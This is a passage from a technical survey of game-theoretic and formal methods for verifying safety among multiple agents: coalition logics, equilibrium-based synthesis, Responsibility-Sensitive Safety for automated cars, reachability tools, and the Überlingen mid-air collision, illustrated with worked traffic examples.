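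### Giving the clock to a third player

dGL3 can prevent the stopped-clock trick from dGLsc by giving the clock to a player outside the coalition. Butte's paper does not contain the following example, but it follows from the definitions.

Two cars are 20 m apart, approaching head-on at a combined speed v of 10 m/s. Each can reduce this speed by 1.5 m/s every second by braking. Players 1 and 2 are the cars, player 3 is the clock, and d is the gap:

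`(a:=0 ∪₁ a:=1.5); (b:=0 ∪₂ b:=1.5); {d′=−v, v′=−(a+b) & v≥0}₃`

Both cars have the safety goal d² ≥ 4, which means they are at least 2 m apart. Player 3 is not in the coalition {1, 2}, so the rule for continuous motion requires this goal to hold at the end of every possible duration. The cars therefore have to meet it throughout the motion.

If both brake, the gap after t seconds is 20 − 10t + 1.5t². It is smallest when the cars stop after 3.3 seconds. They are still 3.3 m apart then, so the coalition wins. Car 1 cannot win alone, because if car 2 doesn't brake, the gap falls to 2 m after about 2.1 seconds.

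The modeller still has to watch for several mistakes:

- **The clock must not join the cars.** The formula `◇K₁` covers every coalition that includes car 1, even those that include the clock. If player 3's goal is "true", car 1 and the clock win together by stopping at once, even if neither car has brakes. Giving player 3 the goal "false" rules this out, because no coalition that includes the clock can then meet all its goals.
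- **Safety belongs in the goals.** In dGLsc, the repair was to put safety into the evolution domain. Here that would hide the crash, because the motion would have to end before the gap fell below 2 m, and the cars would be safe for every duration that remained.
- **The clock player must also control any loop around the motion.** If a car decided when to stop repeating, the coalition could play on after a collision and end the game once the cars had moved apart.
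- **Progress needs a deadline.** A clock that can stop at 0 seconds prevents any car from getting anywhere. At the merge, car A could have the goal "if 4 seconds have passed, A has reached the merge", which also holds if the clock stops early.

### Coalitions in other game logics

Logicians reasoned about coalitions long before dGL3. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), the formula `⟪A⟫φ` means that the coalition A has a strategy that guarantees φ whatever the other agents do. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2026) describes ATL as a common way to reason about what agents in a multi-agent system can do. ATL formulas describe a transition system in which all agents choose their moves at the same time, and each combination of moves leads to a new state.

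ATL can state directly that a condition holds at every step, so a coalition gains nothing by reaching a safe state and stopping there. Its simultaneous moves are also closer to traffic than strict turn-taking, but they don't solve the coordination problem of two cars that meet on a narrow road and must swerve to matching sides. In ATL, the cars can guarantee a safe pass only as a coalition, because its members follow a joint strategy. Like dGL3, ATL assumes that they have already agreed on a side.

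Butte and Platzer point out two differences between ATL and their own approach. An ATL formula doesn't contain the game, so a valid formula has to be true in every game, and only very general statements are. ATL formulas also express whether a coalition can reach an outcome, without giving every player a goal. The first difference matters for theorem proving, but much less when an engineer checks a formula against a model of one particular system.

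*Trigger-Based Discretization of Hybrid Games for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hamarneh and Schwammberger, 2025) takes that approach. In its example, three robots carry items along warehouse aisles and must not collide. A robot could change speed at any moment, so a verifier would have infinitely many moments to consider. Each robot therefore chooses a trigger, a condition that prompts it to act. A robot might act when it reaches the intersection where it wants to turn, or when the free space ahead shrinks to its safety distance. There must be a first moment when the condition is true, so x ≥ 2 can be a trigger but x > 2 cannot.

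The printed example joins a robot's two conditions with "and", which would make the robot ignore an obstacle until it reached its intersection. *Hybrid Games with Triggers*, Hamarneh's earlier account of the idea, uses "or", which fits the description.

No robot acts until a trigger becomes true, so the analysis can jump from one such moment to the next. Robots whose triggers become true at the same time act together. These jumps turn the hybrid game into a discrete one with countably many states, and an agent has a winning strategy in the discrete game exactly when it has one in the hybrid game. In an earlier paper, Hamarneh called the resulting problem decidable, but Hamarneh and Schwammberger state that reachability remains undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case.

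They express the winning condition for a coalition I in ATL\*, a more expressive version of ATL. The coalition wins a play in either of two ways:

- It achieves its goal, and time goes on forever.
- Time stops advancing, but no member of I is to blame, because each member acts only finitely often.

Without this rule, a robot could avoid a collision by acting at ever shorter intervals, so that the moment of impact never came. In dGL3, the modeller prevents this by not giving the coalition control of time. Hamarneh and Schwammberger let every agent interrupt the motion but don't let a coalition benefit from stalling it.

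Triggers also restrict the outsiders, who can act only when a condition from a fixed, finite list becomes true. This is a weaker assumption than assuming they are friendly, because an outsider may still choose the most harmful action available at that moment. But the proof no longer covers a robot that brakes for a reason not on the list, such as a low battery.

### Which coalition forms, and whether it lasts

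A dGL3 proof shows that a coalition could win if it formed. At the filling station, the attendant could win with either driver, and the formula doesn't determine which driver gets the fuel.

In cooperative game theory, a standard test of whether an agreement is stable is whether its outcome is in the core, meaning that no coalition could break away and make all its members better off. At the filling station, no driver can get fuel without the attendant, who is already satisfied and can never become better off. Every outcome is therefore in the core, even one where nobody gets any fuel.

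A stricter test also rejects an outcome if a coalition could make one member better off and none worse off. Under this test, no outcome is stable. If the attendant serves driver 1, it could break away with driver 3, and if it serves driver 3, it could break away with driver 1. The two tests differ only in whether they assume an indifferent attendant would switch sides, and yes-or-no goals contain no information about that. A small payment could determine whether the attendant switches, but the model would have to include the payment and the attendant's wish for it.

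The definitions also keep a coalition fixed for the whole game, although Butte describes players as forming coalitions at will during play. A modeller can change the coalition between two games by nesting formulas, for example to claim that players 1 and 2 can reach a state from which players 2 and 3 can win. The formula then fixes when the switch happens, and the coalition cannot change between rounds of a loop.

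Members may have a reason to leave before then. In the juice example from dGLsc, the player who pours second already has everything it needs when its turn comes. A dGL3 coalition is binding, so both players keep working towards the joint goal anyway. At the merge, B has a better reason to keep the agreement, because braking protects B. A designer who relies on a coalition therefore needs to check, after each move, whether the members who still have to act would lose something by leaving.

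*Dynamic Coalitions in Games on Graphs with Preferences over Temporal Goals* (2025) gives a method for determining which coalitions should form and what their members should do, in a class of discrete games where players have preferences over several goals. A leader picks the coalition in each round, and the players left out follow admissible strategies, which are roughly those that no alternative clearly improves on. This could suit a warehouse whose operator assigns robots to teams, but cars from different manufacturers that meet at a merge have no such leader.

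## Assuming the other agents play an equilibrium

Cars that meet at a merge have no leader to organize them into a coalition, but each driver has a goal and will try to reach it. Some researchers therefore count a system as correct if the required property holds whenever every agent pursues its own goal well. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) argues that a system is usually supposed to work only when the agents around it act in line with their own objectives.

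Pursuing a goal well has to be defined carefully, because A's best move depends on B's and vice versa. Game theorists resolve this circularity using equilibria.

### Empty threats at the merge

A strategy profile assigns a strategy to every player. It is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

If each car at the merge gets a payoff of 0 for a crash, 1 for yielding (whether or not the other car goes) and 2 for going first, the payoffs put safety first and progress second. A single yes-or-no goal could not express this ranking.

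Suppose A moves first and B sees the move. In one Nash equilibrium, A yields and B plans to go whatever A does. B gets 2 and cannot do better. A gets 1 and would get 0 by going, since B's plan would then cause a crash. But if A did go, B would get 0 by going and 1 by yielding, so B would yield. B's plan is therefore an empty threat, the same one that kept A from going first in dGL.

Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009), in *Rational Synthesis*, illustrate the problem with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. In one Nash equilibrium, the first player demands everything and the second rejects every proposal, although rejecting any offer above zero would be irrational.

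A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including those the players never reach. At the merge, we can find it by working backwards. If A has gone, B yields, because yielding gives B 1 and going gives it 0. If A has yielded, B goes, because going gives B 2 and yielding gives it 1. A therefore gets 2 by going and 1 by yielding, so A goes and B yields. Under dGLsc, neither car could win if both wanted to go first. Here both still want to go first, but after A has gone, B would lose its payoff of 1 by going too.

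### When the cars decide at once

If neither car sees the other's choice, the payoffs are:

| | B yields | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | A 1, B 1 | A 1, B 2 |
| **A goes** | A 2, B 1 | A 0, B 0 |

In the two pure equilibria, which involve no randomness, one car goes and the other yields. There is also a mixed equilibrium. If B goes with probability q, A expects 2(1 − q) from going and 1 from yielding. A is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so q = 1/2, and the same calculation for B shows that A also goes with probability 1/2. The cars then crash one time in four and both stop one time in four. Each expects a payoff of 1, the same as it would get by always yielding.

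The crash rate depends heavily on the payoffs. If a crash has a payoff of −1000, the condition becomes 2(1 − q) − 1000q = 1, so each car goes with probability 1/1002. They crash about once in a million encounters, but both stop in 99.8% of them.

Although neither pure equilibrium contains a crash, the cars crash if A follows the equilibrium where A goes and B follows the one where B goes. Each car has acted rationally given what it expected of the other. Because the payoffs are symmetric, the cars can't determine from the game which equilibrium to expect.

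A signal that both cars can see, such as a coin toss that decides which one goes, solves this. Each car can tell from the signal what the other will do, so neither gains by disobeying. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Each car's expected payoff is 1.5, and they never crash. A traffic light can provide such a signal, but someone has to install it first.

### Rational synthesis

Ordinary synthesis is the automatic construction of a system that meets its specification whatever its environment does. In rational synthesis, the designer also supplies the goals of the other agents. Fisman and colleagues write all the goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for properties such as "always" and "eventually". Their algorithm looks for a strategy for every agent, including the system, such that:

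- the system reaches its goal if everyone follows the strategies
- once the system's strategy is fixed, the other agents' strategies form an equilibrium

In their example, two computers share files. Each has the goal of downloading infinitely often, which requires the other to upload, but uploading does nothing for the uploader's own goal. Neither computer has a strategy that guarantees its downloads if the other refuses to upload. But one computer can announce that it will upload in the first round and then copy what the other did in the previous round. The other can then keep downloading only if it keeps uploading. The first computer's strategy thus gives the other a reason to help, whereas dGLsc would get this help from its tie-break rule.

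This version is called cooperative because the designer chooses the equilibrium and suggests it to the other agents. Fisman and colleagues compare this to a published technical standard. Programmers who implement a standard expect their programs to interact with others that implement it, and if the standard is an equilibrium, nobody gains by departing from it. Fisman and colleagues also concede that a Nash equilibrium guarantees nothing once another player departs.

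The equilibrium requirement can be very weak when goals are yes-or-no. If every agent reaches its goal, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, since no agent can do better. The two cars that must swerve to matching sides are in equilibrium if both swerve right and also if both swerve left, so they may still crash unless someone tells them which side to choose.

The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the computing time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the goals, as in ordinary synthesis. The published hardness proof contains a small error. It translates ordinary synthesis into rational synthesis with an agent whose goal is "true", but any strategy the designer suggests satisfies that goal, which makes the problem much easier. The proof works if the agent's goal is the opposite of the system's.

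In non-cooperative rational synthesis, the system declares its strategy, and the other agents may respond with any strategies that form an equilibrium (Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues, 2024, *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives*). The designer cannot choose the equilibrium, so the system's strategy has to succeed against all of these responses.

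This is a much stronger guarantee, but it relies on the declaration. Suppose the cars at the merge decide at the same time, and A declares that it will go. B's only rational response is to yield, so A's design is correct. But B's designer can use the same argument to build a car that always goes. In each proof, the other car is the one that responds, so both cars go and they crash.

### Rational verification

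Rational verification starts from an existing system. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib, Perelli and Wooldridge, 2020) presents the tool EVE. The user supplies a model of the agents, an LTL goal for each agent and an LTL claim. EVE then checks whether the claim holds on some run, or on every run, that can result from a Nash equilibrium.

A designer interested in safety would normally ask whether a claim holds in every equilibrium. When the cars at the merge decide simultaneously, "no crash" is true in every pure equilibrium, so the merge would pass a check that leaves out random strategies. In the mixed equilibrium, however, the cars can crash. Even a check that includes the mixed equilibrium doesn't consider cars that follow different equilibria.

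Asking whether a claim holds in some Nash equilibrium can also reintroduce empty threats. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) studies games in which each agent wants a high long-run average payoff. It turns the question into a search for a path that satisfies the claim and gives every agent at least as much as the others could limit it to if it deviated. The others need not want to carry out that punishment, so in the merge example the threat of a crash would count.

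*Rational verification and checking* also covers subgame-perfect equilibria, which exclude these threats. One of its problems is to check, from a finite description of the controllers that car A might use, whether A reaches its goal with each of them, whatever rational response the other agents choose. This is close to what A's maker would want to know.

### What an agent does when it has nothing to gain

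All these methods must handle ties, which are common when goals are yes-or-no. dGLsc breaks a tie in the other player's favour as long as both can win. Secure equilibrium, which Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński introduced, breaks ties against the other player. *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017) calls this a "malevolent preference". In an example from *Secure Equilibria in Weighted Games*, a player that receives 4 either way prefers the other to receive 3 rather than 4.

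With more than two players, harming one may help another. *Complexity of the Existence of Constrained Secure Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (2025) therefore assumes that a player prefers to harm others only when at least one of them loses and none gains.

A designer can use secure equilibria without believing that other agents are spiteful. *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, 2015) cites a result that secure equilibria are the Nash equilibria that represent enforceable contracts between two players. If B can hurt A only by giving up its own goal, A doesn't need B's goodwill. The trade of tomato juice for orange juice isn't enforceable in this way, because the player who pours second can refuse to pour without giving up its own goal.

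Brenguier and colleagues propose the weaker assumption that no agent plays a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy does at least as well against everything the other agents might do, and better in at least one case. Strategies that are not dominated are called admissible. In assume-admissible synthesis, every agent needs an admissible strategy that wins against all admissible strategies of the others.

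An agent playing an admissible strategy never moves from a state where it could still win to one where it cannot. This is close to dGLsc's rule that players never lose on purpose. But if an agent has several admissible strategies, the method does not assume which one it will choose.

The table compares these assumptions when A moves first and wants to go while B yields. Each goal is either met or not met, and each entry shows whether A can count on reaching its goal.

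| B's goal | dGLsc | Cooperative synthesis | Non-cooperative synthesis | Secure equilibrium | Admissible strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| no crash | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no crash, and B goes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| the opposite of A's goal | no | no | no | no | no |

The last three columns agree because each lets A rely on B only when B would lose something by not yielding. dGLsc also lets A rely on B when B has already won. Cooperative synthesis lets A rely on B even after B has lost, because B then has no reason to reject the designer's suggestion. With the payoffs 0, 1 and 2, these disagreements disappear because yielding is strictly better for B once A has gone, so there is no tie to break.

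Admissibility has a practical advantage when different companies build the agents. In an example from Brenguier and colleagues, an operating system's scheduler must grant requests from a device driver. One solution that satisfies most of the older methods prescribes an exact order of requests and grants. If the driver ever departs from that order, the scheduler never grants anything again. This solution is formally an equilibrium, but it is useless in practice. The assume-admissible solution works with any driver that keeps making requests and waits for each one to be granted before repeating it.

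They also prove that the agents can choose their strategies independently. If each agent's strategy passes the assume-admissible test, any combination of these strategies meets every agent's goals. Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria lack this property, as in the example where two cars follow different equilibria and crash. The guarantee still requires each designer to know the other agents' goals.

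The drawback is that there may be no solution. If two cars must swerve to matching sides at the same moment, each has two admissible choices, left and right, and neither wins against both of the other car's choices. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) suggests a compromise in which the system must work for any behaviour of the other agents that does not reduce their payoffs, instead of only for one exact equilibrium.

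### Equilibria with chance and graded payoffs

PRISM-games, a tool for checking probabilistic models, can represent both the chance that a sensor or brake fails and how bad each outcome is for each driver. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes how it handles concurrent stochastic games, in which all players choose at once and chance helps determine the next state. The tool can compute equilibria as well as worst-case guarantees. If there are several equilibria, the user can ask for the one with the highest total payoff or the one with the smallest difference between the players' payoffs.

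One of their examples has three cars at an intersection. Car 2's path crosses the paths of cars 1 and 3, which do not cross each other. A car that gets through safely receives 5, and one that yields receives −5, or −10 if all three yield. In a crash, a car with the right of way receives −100 and a car that should have yielded receives −1000.

| Equilibrium | What the cars do | Expected payoffs of cars 1, 2 and 3 |
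|---|---|---|
| highest total | cars 1 and 3 go, car 2 yields | 5, −5, 5 |
| most equal, no shared signal | car 1 yields, car 2 yields with probability 0.864, car 3 with probability 0.985 | −9.25, −9.93, −9.32 |
| most equal, with a shared signal | a fair coin decides between car 2 and the other two | 0, 0, 0 |

Without a signal, the most equal Nash equilibrium gives each car little more than the −10 it would get if all three always yielded. All three cars stop about 85% of the time, and cars 2 and 3 still crash in about 0.2% of encounters. With a signal, the cars can take turns and never crash.

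Kwiatkowska and colleagues then make car 2 reckless by changing its payoff from −1000 to −4.5 for the case where all three cars go. It gets −5 for yielding to the other two, so it would now rather crash. In the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, cars 1 and 3 yield and car 2 goes first. The tool correctly predicts how rational drivers could accommodate a reckless one, but a designer who treats this equilibrium as the desired behaviour would be rewarding recklessness.

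These calculations require exact probabilities. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games to probabilities known only to lie within an interval. An extra player, called nature, picks the worst values in the interval. In a zero-sum game, nature sides with the opponent. When the players have separate goals, nature minimises their total payoff. A robust equilibrium must remain an equilibrium for every possible value, and He and Parker show that one may not exist, even if the game has an equilibrium for each value taken separately.

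The merge illustrates why. Suppose A moves first and B's brakes work with probability p. A's expected payoff is 2p if A goes and B tries to yield, and 1 if A yields, so A should go if p is above 1/2 and yield if p is below 1/2. If the designer knows only that p is between 0.4 and 0.6, neither choice is right for every p in that range.

If p is between 0.9 and 0.99, going is always right for A and the equilibrium is robust, but the cars still crash in 1% to 10% of encounters. With payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, A will accept a crash risk of up to one half to go first. A robust equilibrium can therefore be unsafe, so a designer also has to check the probability of a crash.

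In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) check separately whether the agents play an equilibrium. Their agents do not know the game's probabilities and learn by playing it repeatedly. Each agent aims to achieve a goal, such as "reach the target and never collide", with at least a given probability. After training, Adalat and colleagues use new runs to estimate how often the agents succeed. They then retrain one agent at a time, with the others fixed, to see whether it can do better.

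For each of eight games, they report results for the agent and learning method with the highest success rate in an initial evaluation. All eight agents had estimated success rates above their minimum, but in a game about harvesting a shared resource, the margin was within the statistical error. Retraining in that game also raised the agents' success probabilities by a combined 0.206, compared with less than 0.05 in the other seven. A small gain suggests that the strategies are close to an equilibrium but does not prove it, because a longer search might find a better response.

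Nash-Q, the one learning method with a convergence proof, finished only on the simplest game, a repeated two-player matrix game. It had not finished on the others after 96 hours. When a game has several equilibria, a small estimation error can also make the algorithm switch from one to another, so to prove convergence, Adalat and colleagues have to assume that small errors change the selected equilibrium's payoffs only slightly.

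### Continuous motion

Most of these methods work on games with finitely many states and discrete steps. Butte points out that rational synthesis cannot handle hybrid dynamics. dGLsc and dGL3 also work backwards, much as one does to find a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but they use formulas instead of a game tree. Butte and Platzer explain that a game tree for continuous motion could have uncountably many branches at a single decision.

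Kwiatkowska and colleagues come closer to modelling vehicles with an example of two aircraft, each with a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to issue advisories. The aircraft's altitudes and climb rates are real numbers, but the pilots choose accelerations only once per second, from a short list. When both pilots try to increase their vertical separation, the aircraft reach a safe distance sooner under the equilibrium strategies than a worst-case analysis would suggest.

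The result depends on what the pilots value. In another version, the payoffs also include fuel use and the pilots' trust in the advisories. With 3 seconds left before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, both pilots do best by following the advisories. With 4 seconds left, the best joint strategy has one pilot ignore an advisory at some point.

These calculations start from one given state and cover a fixed number of steps. They can also miss a collision that happens between steps. Suppose two cars are 25 m apart and approach each other at a combined 10 m/s without braking. They collide after 2.5 seconds, but checking only at whole seconds gives gaps of 25, 15, 5 and −5 m, so the cars are at least 5 m apart at every check.

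## Assuming the other agents follow known rules

Equilibrium methods require each designer to know what the other agents want. Drivers rarely know this about each other and mostly manage without it. A driver crossing on green doesn't need to know whether drivers on the side road are in a hurry, because the law requires them to stop either way. Some engineers base safety proofs on the same idea. Every vehicle has published duties, and a proof about one vehicle may assume that the others fulfil theirs.

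The best-known set of such duties is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) begins with a car surrounded by other cars on a busy highway. If those cars close in, it has nowhere to go. Since no rule can guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, RSS aims to guarantee that it will never cause one.

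The standard comes from tort law, where people owe a "duty of care" when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues interpret this duty through five rules:

- A car must not run into the back of another.
- It must not cut in recklessly.
- It must not insist on its right of way.
- It must take extra care where its view is limited.
- It must avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

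### How far behind to drive

The first rule becomes a minimum distance. In the worst case that RSS considers, the car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The follower takes ρ seconds to react, may still be accelerating during that time, and then brakes. The smallest safe gap is:

`d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)`

If the result is negative, d is zero. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The rear car's maximum acceleration while it reacts is a, the braking it guarantees afterwards is b, and the hardest braking it expects from the front car is B. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

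Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, and the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during its reaction time of 1 s, then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 21 m before it brakes and 60.5 m while braking, 81.5 m in total. If the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s², it may stop in only 25 m, so the gap must be at least 56.5 m. If the car ahead brakes at 4 m/s² at most, it needs at least 50 m to stop, and a gap of 31.5 m is enough.

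| Hardest braking expected from the car ahead | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 31.5 m | 1,970 |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | 1,080 |
| no limit | 81.5 m | 830 |

The last column assumes that every car is 5 m long and drives at the minimum gap.

The follower cannot see how hard the front car can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum, B, and that a very large B would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set B. If the front car brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², a follower that keeps a gap of 31.5 m and does only what the rule requires hits the stopped car at about 14 m/s.

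This is still a worst-case proof, like the ACAS X game proofs, because the front car may do anything within its limits. But in those proofs the limit was the most the intruder could physically do. Here B can be lower than the car's maximum braking, in which case the proof also relies on the driver not braking harder than B.

Hasuo (2022) proves the same formula in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* and points out that it requires b to be smaller than B. The formula also works when they are equal, as in the 31.5 m case, but it can fail when b is larger. If the car ahead brakes at only 2 m/s², the formula gives a gap of zero. The follower actually needs 6 m, because it is faster than the car ahead for the first three seconds and closes in before its stronger brakes take effect.

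Hasuo also cites example values with a reaction time of 0.3 s. With B at 8 m/s² and the other values unchanged, this reduces the gap from 56.5 m to 34.1 m. The quicker reaction reduces the gap almost as much as the optimistic assumption about the car ahead, and the follower's designer can test the reaction time.

### Who yields at the merge

Rules can also determine which car brakes at the merge. Suppose the road markings give A priority. RSS then requires B to be able to stop before the merge, even if it accelerates while reacting. At 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 1 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 5 m/s², B needs 25.4 m to stop. It is that far from the merge after about 1.5 s and must start braking within another second, while A may drive on normally.

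Two cars from different manufacturers reach the same answer as long as both can determine which has priority, so neither designer has to guess the other car's aims. Road markings serve as the shared signal in a correlated equilibrium.

If B doesn't brake, the fifth rule still requires A to avoid the crash if it can. A may plan its escape on the assumption that B will continue as it is. If both cars have kept a steady speed, they are 15.4 m from the merge when B should have started braking. A needs 10 m to stop, so it has about half a second to notice that B has broken the rule. If it takes a full second, A cannot stop in time, and B is responsible for the crash under RSS.

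The rules also cover car C, which follows B. In dGL3, A could rely on C only by including it in a coalition. RSS already requires C to stay far enough behind B to stop safely when B brakes.

A car with several neighbours works out its duty towards each one separately. On an ordinary road, each duty to cars ahead sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the duties so that they would not conflict. If a car also had to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

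### Duties as contracts

Hasuo describes each RSS rule as a pair. The first part is a condition that the car can check from current positions and speeds, such as the minimum gap. The second is a response, usually braking to a stop. A designer then has two things to prove:

- If the condition holds when the response begins, the response avoids a collision, provided that the other vehicles act responsibly.
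- The response is itself responsible, so other vehicles can rely on it.

RSS works like a contract between agents, in that A must behave as B's proof assumes. A dGL proof about A doesn't have to guarantee anything for B.

The second part is harder to formalize. For the following distance, Hasuo proves the first part mathematically but argues only informally for the second, because the principles behind the rules have no formal definition. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) translates some of the rules into a logic of obligation, partly to expose ambiguities that are easy to miss in ordinary language.

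Hasuo's group has also developed a program logic for RSS, called dFHL. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains its basic statement:

`[P] α [Q] : S`

If P holds at the start, the program α terminates with Q true, and S holds throughout. For a car pulling over, S could be "no collision" and Q could be "stopped at the chosen place on the shoulder". S must hold at every moment and the car must still achieve Q, so stopping the clock early doesn't make an unsafe car look safe, though it could in dGLsc.

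Proofs in dFHL can also be combined. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) describes how to prove that one manoeuvre ends where the next can safely begin, and then use that proof in a proof about both manoeuvres. For following distance, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that no collisions occur, using KeYmaera X, the theorem prover also used for the ACAS X proofs.

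Each rule covers only one kind of situation, and Hasuo warns that the number of driving situations is huge. The proofs don't guarantee safety in situations that no rule covers.

A deeper objection is that a blameless car may still hit someone. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it can drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car isn't responsible. Hasuo sees an advantage in such clear limits, since uncertainty about liability discourages manufacturers from deploying automated cars. But a pedestrian's safety depends on how often people step out, which the rule doesn't change.

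### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, is based on what other road users can be expected to do, whether or not they are supposed to. An overview by its working group, IEEE (2022), defines behaviour as "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

The standard lists assumptions that a safety model must consider in each of a set of common situations. When one car follows another, the model must account for how hard the car ahead may brake. At an intersection, it must also account for speeding up, changes of direction and reaction times. The overview includes road users who violate the right of way, so a designer who follows the standard cannot assume that everybody obeys the traffic lights.

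The overview gives most of these limits as symbols rather than numbers, and cites only two regulatory precedents. German rules allow the assumption that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which gives the 61.5 m gap in the table. A United Nations regulation on automatic lane keeping classifies braking above 5 m/s² by the automated system as an emergency manoeuvre.

Choosing the numbers is difficult because pedestrians' speeds vary so much. The working group's literature review found average walking speeds of 1.5 to 1.93 m/s at crosswalks and a maximum running speed of 12.4 m/s, about as fast as a world-record sprinter. A car that allowed for a sprinter at every kerb would hardly move in a city, but allowing only for the average speed would underestimate how fast many pedestrians move.

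The IEEE working group's page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, lists a later guide, IEEE 3321-2024, with methods for finding and validating these values. According to the page, IEEE 2846 leaves out errors of perception and prediction and doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. For example, a car may use the right limit for a pedestrian's speed but fail to detect the pedestrian.

### When the designer has every agent's program

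A designer can assume even more about the other agents by including their decision programs in the model. This is possible, for example, in a warehouse where one company runs all the robots. *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking such systems. The user writes each agent's decision logic in Python and adds a map and a description of what each agent's sensors can detect. Verse turns these into a hybrid system and calculates which states that system can reach within a fixed time.

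If the other agents follow known rules, we can return to the simplest question about a hybrid system, which is whether every reachable state is safe. The merge failed that test because both cars could choose to go. It would pass if B's program always yielded when A went, which would rule out the run where they crash.

Verse starts with a range of positions and speeds and calculates boxes meant to contain every state that can follow. When an agent could make different decisions from within a box, the calculation branches. The boxes usually contain some unreachable states too, so Verse may raise a false alarm.

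In one test, Verse checked seven cars on a five-lane road in 90 seconds on a laptop, exploring 37 combinations of the cars' driving modes. Li and colleagues compared it with another tool, JuliaReach, on lines of two to four braking cars and on a lane change. Verse was 21 to 43 times faster because it builds only the combinations that the cars can reach. For four braking cars, it needed 11 of the 81 possible combinations.

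Verse is fast but less precise than JuliaReach. The true minimum distance between the braking cars was 11.5 to 12.9 m. Verse could guarantee 11.13 m with two cars but only 4.26 m with four, because uncertainty about each car's braking carries over to the car behind. JuliaReach guaranteed about 12 m in both cases.

Results can also depend on details of the scenario. Li and colleagues changed one line of a model to move three cars from straight lanes to a curved road, and the cars, which had been safe, could then violate the safety condition. Verse also cannot yet represent cars that continuously adjust their speed to their neighbours, because agents influence each other only when they switch modes.

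Simultaneous decisions cause another problem. Suppose two cars are on either side of an empty middle lane, and each is programmed to move into it unless it sees the other already doing so. If they decide at the same instant, both move and may collide. In the formal model behind Verse, only one agent switches at a time, and the second sees what the first has done. Li and colleagues argue that considering both orders is enough, but in either order the second car stays in its lane, so the model misses the possible crash even though it represents both cars' programs exactly.

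### Two sets of instructions over Überlingen

Aviation's strict rules and trained operators didn't prevent the collision over Überlingen on the night of 1 July 2002. According to the official German investigation, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were on converging courses. The air traffic controller noticed too late and told the Tupolev to descend, but the aircraft's collision avoidance system, TCAS, issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

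The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction, although one of them pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended, and they collided 36 seconds after the Boeing received its instruction to descend, killing all 71 people on board.

Each crew was following instructions from a recognised source. If just one aircraft had descended, the two would probably have missed each other. The BFU lists the Tupolev crew's decision as an immediate cause, but it also blames the regulations and instructions for TCAS from aviation authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. Neither crew could therefore predict what the other would do just by assuming it would follow the rules.

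The remedy was to give TCAS instructions priority over the controller's. The BFU's *Investigation Report May 2004* concludes that crews must obey a TCAS instruction at once and tell the controller afterwards, because the system makes sense only if crews worldwide comply. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol ranks these instructions above everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* notes that the International Civil Aviation Organization now also puts TCAS above the controller.

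The new priority makes the other crew's behaviour easier to predict. Engineers also changed the software, which helps when that prediction is wrong. Version 7.1 of TCAS II is better at reversing its instructions when one aircraft doesn't comply.

### Closed freeways and crash rates

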